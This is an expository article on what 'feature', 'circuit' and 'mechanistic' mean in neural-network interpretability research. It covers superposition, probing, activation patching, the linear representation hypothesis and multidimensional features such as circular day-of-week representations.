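# What "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic" mean in interpretability research

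## What researchers look at inside a neural network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network works by examining its internal parts as well as its inputs and outputs. This is needed because engineers write a training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

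Researchers who look inside a neural network may say that it has a "feature" for curves, that a "circuit" carries out some task, or that their explanation is "mechanistic". Each of these words has several meanings. Comparing the meanings requires first knowing what parts a network has and what a researcher can do with them.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation, and it changes with the network's input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

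Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. If a layer has 500 neurons, an input produces 500 activations there, and researchers treat that list as a vector, a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It applies the same neurons at every position on a grid laid over the image, so each layer has one activation vector per position.

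Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Each layer makes two additions:

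new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. For a given position, a head calculates a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head could carry information about the Colosseum to the position of "in", where the model predicts the next token. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

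*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that earlier layers write to and later layers read from. The stream does no computing of its own. It is also narrow, since a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would give a model that behaves identically. This does not work for a layer of neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It is therefore at least reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but it makes little sense to ask this about a single coordinate of the residual stream.

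### Neurons and directions

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at one particular angle, and researchers have studied them in great detail. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. One example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert examined in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, with an added term that pushed for varied results. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. It rejects the idea that these share some subtle property, because the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork.

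A researcher can't tell from a high activation in neuron 55 whether the image contains a cat or a car, but might be able to tell from a combination of neurons. Suppose a second neuron in the layer responded just as strongly to car fronts and to nothing else. Subtracting its activation from that of neuron 55 would cancel the response to cars and leave a number that tracks cats. These weights (one for neuron 55, minus one for the second neuron, zero for the rest) define a direction in activation space. In general, a direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and researchers read it by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. A single neuron is the special case with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others.

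This kind of separation works in real networks, at least sometimes. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron that responded to both scuba divers and underwater scenes such as coral. They clustered the images that activated it most, using the whole layer's activations, and found a direction for each cluster that responded to only one kind of image. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined a neuron that fires for curves at two very different angles. She used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network used to find useful directions, to split the neuron into two single-curve directions and a leftover that still responded to both. The leftover shrank as she tightened the autoencoder's settings. These results don't mean that every direction is meaningful. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert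 found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

### Superposition

Why would training produce polysemantic neurons at all? The leading explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. ("Feature" here means, loosely, anything the network keeps track of.) Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. Give each feature a vector of length one, and place the vectors 120 degrees apart:

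d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of these vectors has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readouts along d₁, d₂, d₃ | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is perfect. When two are active, the readouts identify the correct pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as when no features are active.

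The triangle works better than giving two features an axis each and dropping the third when the features seldom occur together. If each feature is active one time in twenty, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004, against 0.05 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, the triangle's error is slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.50.

Trained networks show the same dependence on how often features are active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.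 At 90 per cent, they stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. In the triangle example, whichever two perpendicular axes one picks as the "neurons", each axis overlaps with at least two of the three feature directions. But polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence of superposition, because they can also form in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. Partly for this reason, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

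### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which for a yes-or-no property amounts to finding one direction that separates the two cases. To test whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers collect activation vectors for many labelled words, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy may only mean that the probe memorised its training words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the probe on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches on those. His larger worry is that even without memorisation, high accuracy shows only that the information is present, and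 the model may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example with a probe for true and false statements. The internal components that lined up best with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as components chosen using activation statistics.

To find out what a model uses, researchers perform interventions, in which they change an activation while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. A simple intervention is to add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream. Researchers have made language models more or less likely to refuse requests by doing this with a single direction. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result doesn't show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

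Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. If the model then fails at a task, the component mattered. Zero is the crudest replacement, since it has no special meaning for many components and may never occur in normal use. If the model still succeeds, the result is also hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup" attention heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head and then do much of its job. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

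Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give an example with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and position with the saved vector from the word "Tower".

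The model answers "Paris" when given the vector from layer 20. Because the prompts are otherwise alike, the change suggests that the vector carries information about the landmark, not just that the text is English or concerns a location. Patching an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results. If an output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, in idealised cases, patching one place at a time cannot detect certain interactions between places.

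### The vocabulary of "Zoom In"

"Feature" and "circuit" are prominent terms in the field largely because of *Zoom In*. Chris Olah and five colleagues, all then at OpenAI, published it in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020 to introduce a series of articles about the insides of vision models. They took early cell biology as their precedent. In 1839, Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, one of which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues made three claims of their own, which they called "deliberately speculative".

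"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claimed that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", that features correspond to directions, and that researchers can study them rigorously. Its main example was a group of curve neurons. Artificial images of curves activated each neuron only when the curve was near the expected angle, and rotating an image shifted the activity from one curve neuron to the next. When the researchers set weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

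"Zoom In" also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, and that one can read an algorithm off those weights. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining evidence of windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, instead of having its own neuron. The essay called this "superposition".

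The last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper reported curve detectors in several vision models, but described its evidence as anecdotal.

The glossary at the end of the essay defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, with neurons or directions as its nodes and the weights between adjacent layers as its edges. It defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that takes an image and returns a number, and adds that features in neural networks are directions, and often single neurons. A *meaningful* feature responds to a property that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

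These definitions overlap but are not equivalent. Every direction gives a scalar function of the input, computed by projecting the layer's activations onto that direction. But some scalar functions, such as the number of red pixels in a photograph, may not correspond to any direction in a given layer. Neuron 55 counts as a feature under either definition, yet it matches no single property of the image. Universality requires another definition because two networks have different activation spaces, so they can't literally share a direction. A feature they share must be the property they detect or the function they compute. Since circuits connect features, any doubt about what a feature is also applies to circuits.

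Later work has not settled on a definition of "feature". In 2022, Olah wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition is "surprisingly hard" to give. In 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* defined an activation feature as a number extracted from an activation, while Barez and colleagues defined a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. They also trace modern "mechanistic interpretability" to the programme that *Zoom In* launched.

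There are three questions to answer. Is a feature a property of the input, a direction in activation space, a unit of a sparse autoencoder, or a variable in the network's computation? What must a subgraph do to count as a circuit, and what should researchers conclude when tests of this disagree? Does "mechanistic" describe a kind of explanation or the community that produces it?

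## Features as properties of the input

### How recent papers define "feature"

Recent papers disagree about whether a feature is something in the input or something in the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. On these definitions, a feature can be a curve in a photograph, but not the neuron that responds to it.

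Other papers place features inside the network. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, defines them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also defines them as directions, but adds that a direction's interpretation comes from how training made the model use it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things called features.

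Barez and colleagues give the most demanding of these definitions in their survey. They require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Turning the structure up or down should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) define "feature" in two ways in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*. They first describe features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Later they call a latent (one unit of a sparse autoencoder) a feature if its F1 score for some known biological property beats a baseline by more than 0.2, a threshold they describe as "somewhat arbitrary". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The baseline is the F1 score of a classifier that always answers yes, so it rises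 as the property becomes more common. If 10 per cent of the sequences have the property, the baseline is 0.18 and a latent needs more than 0.38. If two-thirds or more have it, no latent can qualify, because it would need a score above 1.

The choice of definition affects which latents count as features. Haque and colleagues found that a latent could track a property closely without letting them control it in the antibodies the model generated. A latent that predicted a property but had no effect on it would be a feature under their definition but not under Barez and colleagues'.

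Machine learning also still uses the word in older senses. In a table of loan applications, the features are the columns, such as income and age. The word has this meaning in "feature attribution" methods that score how much each input variable influenced an output. Researchers also call a network's learned activations features, and *Readout Representation* (2025) calls them "neural features".

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, "feature" means an input variable. The networks had five features because the experimenters fed them five numbers, so the features were known from the start. An image classifier's input variables are its pixels, but researchers who say that it has a feature for curves are not referring to pixels. Applying the toy result to real networks therefore requires another definition of "feature".

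### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for all the properties that neurons and directions respond to. They found "feature" hard to define, so they offered three working definitions and advised against settling on one early.

The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature, much as the glossary of *Zoom In* does. Suppose one function measures how strongly an image suggests a cat, and another does the same for cars. Their sum and difference are functions too, so they also count as features. Elhage and colleagues regard cat and car as features, and cat+car and cat−car as mixtures of features, but the definition gives no reason to prefer the first pair. Nor does arithmetic, since adding the two mixtures and halving the result gives cat, so one could equally call cat the mixture. According to Elhage and colleagues, cat and car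 seem special because they are basic abstractions for reasoning about the data and because the same ones form reliably across models, neither of which the definition requires.

One could instead limit features to properties that people can understand. This may not exclude cat+car, since anyone can understand "a cat or a car". Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature only when a chemist worked it out, even though the network hadn't changed.

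The antibody study shows the restriction in practice. Haque and colleagues compared latents with labels that biologists already had, such as the gene segment behind a sequence, so their test would have missed a latent that tracked something unknown to biologists. Barez and colleagues try to include such cases by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. But they also say they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which would again exclude AlphaFold's structure.

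In their paper, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in vision models of many sizes above some minimum. The combined property "cat+car" should not qualify, assuming a larger version of InceptionV1 would give cats and cars a neuron each instead of combining them in neuron 55. AlphaFold's structure could qualify even if nobody understood it.

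Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular", presumably because researchers wanted the notion of a feature to describe what neurons represent, but the definition relies on the notion of a neuron that represents one property. To check that a neuron in an enormous network is dedicated to cats, a researcher must already know that cat is one property and cat+car is not.

The definition is also hard to apply. It requires only that each feature have a neuron in some sufficiently large network, not that a single network have neurons for every feature, and Elhage and colleagues think that even arbitrarily large networks can keep many of their features in superposition. Finding a neuron dedicated to curves in model after model is therefore good evidence that curves are a feature, but failing to find one doesn't show that they aren't, because a larger model might have it. Elhage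 and colleagues concede that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which is the more common case. Whether something counts as a feature must also depend on the training data, since a network trained only on photographs of furniture wouldn't be expected to dedicate a neuron to dogs, however large it was.

### Vehicle and content

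All three definitions place features in the input. But Elhage and colleagues illustrate the last one by writing that curve detectors "are a feature", and a curve detector is a neuron. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams found the same shift in meaning in *Zoom In*, which uses "feature" both for parts of the network connected by weights and for parts of a dog, such as its head.

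Williams argues that the word "feature" mixes up two things that philosophers of mind keep apart, the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that represents, and the content is the thing outside the network that it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

Take a curve in a photograph and the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to it. The curve is the content, and the neuron's activation is the vehicle. A researcher can paint over the curve and leave the neuron alone, or ablate the neuron and leave the photograph alone. Questions about "the curve feature" then come apart:

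- Does the network represent curves, or only short edges that happen to line up? This is a question about content, and artificial images of curves and edges can help to answer it.
- Does one neuron represent the curve, or a direction across several neurons, and in which layer? This is about the vehicle. When Gorton split a neuron that fires for two different curves, the proposed vehicles changed from one neuron to two directions, but the contents were still curves.
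- Is the representation linear? A curve is almost certainly a nonlinear function of the pixels. The linear representation hypothesis concerns only the step from the curve to the activation vector.
- How many features does a layer have? A layer of 500 neurons can't contain more than 500 neurons. "More features than neurons" makes sense if one counts contents, or the directions that carry them.

A mistake about what a network represents can also look like a discovery about how the network represents it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy whether it was black or white. The two labels differ because a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every turn. The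 black-or-white results alone might have suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

A reader who replied to *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* did not think this was the main confusion, and considered it harder to keep track of the difference between features that researchers find through local statistics and features they find through their effect on the whole computation.

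### What gives a vehicle its content

Separating vehicles from contents doesn't explain what connects them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Calling it a "representation" doesn't settle the question, because in machine learning the word often means any intermediate activation, whether or not it stands for anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how four fields use the word, adopts "internal state" as the neutral term.

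Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests. They apply to a pattern of activations, a property of the input and a task:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

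Harding tests for information with a probe. Write Z for the property, h for the activations and H(Z) for the uncertainty about Z before seeing them. The probe's average loss on new examples then gives a lower bound:

information about Z in h ≥ H(Z) − probe's loss

If half the sentences in a collection have a plural subject, the entropy H(Z) of subject number is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts subject number from the activations with a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. The pattern has to cover many inputs, because a single activation is informative only relative to some scheme for decoding it.

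To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes for the property become less certain, then checks whether the model's output gets worse. But one activation can represent several properties, and the change may affect more than the one being tested. Harding imagines BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, choosing between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". An intervention meant to remove information about singular and plural might also scramble information about the sentence's structure, and the model would then fail for that reason instead. Harding therefore requires that the intervention leave the outputs of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Researchers can meet this requirement only approximately. They also have to decide which probes are reasonable approximations of how the rest of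 the network uses the activation, which Harding considers an open problem.

To illustrate misrepresentation, suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by shifting the activation towards what the probes classify as a noun, while leaving the rest unchanged. If the model's answer improves, the original activation misrepresented the word. Misrepresentation is different from not representing parts of speech at all, in which case the activations would carry no information about them.

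Neuron 55 shows why the last criterion might matter. When it responds to the front of a car, researchers could say that it misrepresents the car as a cat, or that it correctly represents "cat or car front". If they may always widen the content to fit whatever activates a neuron, then no neuron ever misrepresents its input, and "cat or car front" is as good a description of neuron 55's content as "cat".

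Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a version of this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They imagine a network that compares pairs of inputs and treats one mismatched pair as the same. This is an error if we describe the network as computing sameness. Adding an exception for that pair makes the description fit the network perfectly, but then the network's answer no longer counts as an error. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on favouring some descriptions over others that may be more accurate, perhaps because the favoured ones are simpler or predict better.

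*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should help explain a model's successes and misrepresentation its failures, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. The paper also avoids defining representation relative to a task. Under Harding's criteria, the same activations could represent curves when a network sorts animals but not when it sorts paint samples. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

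The definition from Barez and colleagues resembles the first two criteria. "Predictive of" a concept is roughly Information, and "causally relevant to" it is roughly Use, though the definition doesn't require everything else to stay the same. On this definition, a feature is a vehicle together with evidence about its content. This requires stronger evidence than "human-interpretable property" does, but it means that the curve neuron can be a feature and the curve itself cannot.

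### Concepts and propositions

Calling a vehicle a feature doesn't specify what kind of content it has, even when it clearly has one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, which can be true or false, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model could represent a war as something that has happened or as a goal.

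Chalmers applies this to the latents that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge plausibly represents a concept. Another responds to unsafe code and might represent the proposition that the code is unsafe. The "sycophancy" latent is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this latent may reflect a trait of the model and represent nothing. Chalmers therefore treats "feature" as a neutral word that covers more than representations, which means the distinction between vehicle and content doesn't cover every use of it.

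The size of an activation can be ambiguous too. For a property that comes in degrees, such as how positive a review is, a larger activation may mean more of the property. Being the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't come in degrees, so *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* suggests interpreting the size of the activation for such an entity as how strongly the model represents the input as involving it.

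A list of active concepts can also fail to determine which proposition a text expresses. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. The same four concepts would be active if they had swapped countries. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, the probes recovered statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method relied on a part of activation space in which the vectors for a bound name and country share values. Chalmers thinks a sparse autoencoder could not possibly have a unit for every proposition, so researchers will probably need methods of this kind to find propositions. A match between two vectors, rather than a single direction, would then represent "Greg lives in Italy".

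## Features as directions in activation space

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who place features inside the network often identify them with directions. They usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the version Elhage and colleagues gave in 2022, an activation vector is a weighted sum:

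activation vector = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each x is that feature's value on the current input. This value is usually zero. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", whose vector might be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. Under superposition, the number of features, m, is larger than the number of dimensions.

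The formula holds trivially for neuron 55 and the rest of its layer, because any activation vector is a sum of neuron activations times neuron axes. It is informative only if each x also tracks something that people could understand separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. Decomposability means one can describe the activations in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on each other's values. Linearity means each of these features has its own direction.

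A network could represent features without giving each one its own direction. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues show how to store two features, x and y, in a single number. Their method rounds x down to one decimal place and writes the digits of y after it, so x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 become 0.352. The first digit gives x to within a tenth, and the others give y. A later layer can't read x with a weighted sum alone, because it has to remove the digits of y first. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this often. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which can read a feature in one step if it has its own direction.

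But one could also count the stored number, 0.352, as the feature, and then the representation is linear. Elhage and colleagues accept this, and remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. For example, the Othello network's representation of the board looked linear for "mine or yours" and much less so for "black or white". The hypothesis can therefore be tested only after someone has specified the features. Lee and colleagues add that one must also specify the model, the layer and the dataset. Adding and subtracting one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test, but under 30 per cent in a larger test.

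### Circles for days and months

The formula gives each feature's value as a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ask whether some features need more than one. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The length of the list is the feature's dimension.

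Anyone could bundle two unrelated numbers into a list, so the definition needs a test for genuine multi-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis.

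A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts. Points spread around a circle form an irreducible feature, because a point's horizontal position always narrows down its vertical position, however one turns the axes.

Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely each is met. For independence, they calculate how much information one part gives about the other and take the minimum over all rotations. For the second condition, they find the straight line that passes very close to the largest share of the points. A line can pass through two-thirds of the points when three equally common categories sit at the corners of a triangle, but only two-sevenths when seven equally common days sit on a circle, so the days look less like separate categories.

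To find candidates, Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the directions in each dictionary by similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from each group separately and plotted them. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two measures. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The full shape was closer to a cone, because activations also varied in strength.

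The next question was whether models use the circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 managed only 8 and 10, even though it had the circles. They then intervened on Mistral and Llama:

1. Find a plane in which the activations for the seven days form a circle.
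2. Replace the point for the day in the prompt, say Monday, with the point for another day, say Thursday.
3. Set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts, and check whether the model answers as if the prompt had said Thursday.

In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was 2.58 above the original answer's on average, or 2.01 above it when the plane came from the sparse autoencoder. But when the researchers applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still produced a gap of 2.32, while the other had almost no effect. These results show that the circle is sufficient to represent the day of the week. They don't show that the models normally rely on the circle alone, because the experiment removed anything else that might have represented the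 day.

### What "linear" should mean

Do the circles refute the linear representation hypothesis? Chris Olah replied in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), that the formula from 2022 had mixed up two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed using "linear" only for the second, which has two requirements:

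- Composition as addition: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more or less strongly, its vector gets longer or shorter but keeps its direction.

A circle of days can satisfy both. Scaling the point for Monday gives a ray from the origin, and every point on that ray represents Monday at some intensity. Moving to Tuesday requires changing the angle. This predicts roughly the cone that Engels and colleagues found.

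Olah considers mathematical linearity a much more important claim than one-dimensionality. Most existing methods need little change if some features have several dimensions, but if addition and scaling fail, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board". Multidimensional features are also consistent with the evidence from probes and steering, because each day of the week still has a direction even if the days together form one feature. In the later version of their paper, Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and say they dispute only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

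### One feature or seven?

Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. One can describe them as a single two-dimensional feature whose value is an angle. Or one can describe them as seven one-dimensional features, each with a direction that points at its day. Reading the activation vector along Monday's direction then gives:

| Day in the input | Readout along Monday's direction |
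|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday or Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday or Friday | −0.90 |

A neuron that fires only when this readout exceeds 0.7 detects only Monday, and six similar neurons could detect the other days. The seven-feature description therefore works, though less neatly than the hypothesis usually assumes. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the hypothesis for nearly perpendicular directions, where reading along a direction approximately gives the feature's value, but the directions for neighbouring days are far from perpendicular. The threshold also fails if the intensity varies much. For example, a Tuesday at 1.2 times the usual strength reads 0.75 along Monday's direction and activates the Monday neuron.

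*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions. The vectors for the days of the week fit the formula for linear representation, but they aren't linearly accessible, because no weighted sum of their two coordinates is 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day.

The order of the days of the week in activation space could help decide whether they are one feature or seven. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the interesting finding was that the days are in order, not that they share a subspace. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring where one starts and which way one goes around, and a list of seven directions gives no reason to expect calendar order.

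But the order might come from the training text and have nothing to do with how the model calculates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. It proved that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word, and its predictions also matched the representations in large language models. This could explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do the arithmetic.

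Continuity is another possible test. Olah suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour a single feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The late version of each day lay closer to the next day on the circle, and the early version lay closer to the previous day. This is some evidence for a continuous feature, but it is also compatible with a separate feature for each day. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has a component of 0.90 along both days' directions, so both features could be described as partly active.

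Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This result doesn't settle the matter either, because which of seven directions is nearest also depends only on the angle.

A better test would examine the calculation. A model could add two days by rotating the point 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. If so, moving the input slightly from Tuesday towards Wednesday should move the result slightly from Thursday towards Friday. If the model instead used seven neurons with sharp thresholds, the result would change in steps. Running this test requires knowing how later parts of the network use the plane, which the shape of the activations doesn't reveal.

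One might instead choose the more concise description. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend one-dimensional features on these grounds in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. They prove that if the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs. They compare this to someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. That person can describe the pair with one word, but needs two, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", to describe a tree without a sidewalk.

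Under these assumptions, there is a single best list of features, which would resolve the worry about cat+car. But the theorem doesn't single out one description of the seven days if their directions lie exactly in a plane. It requires that no small group of directions can cancel out, and any three directions in a plane cancel with the right weights. The days would meet this requirement only if their directions also differed outside the plane, which is possible in a real model.

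### Curved manifolds

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, a quantity that can take far more than seven values. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so the count looked like a one-dimensional feature.

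When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve. Capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions, whereas a straight line would have needed one. The probe's direction tracks the count, but the representation doesn't lie along that direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that a linear probe can locally read a numerical property from activations that lie on a strongly curved shape.

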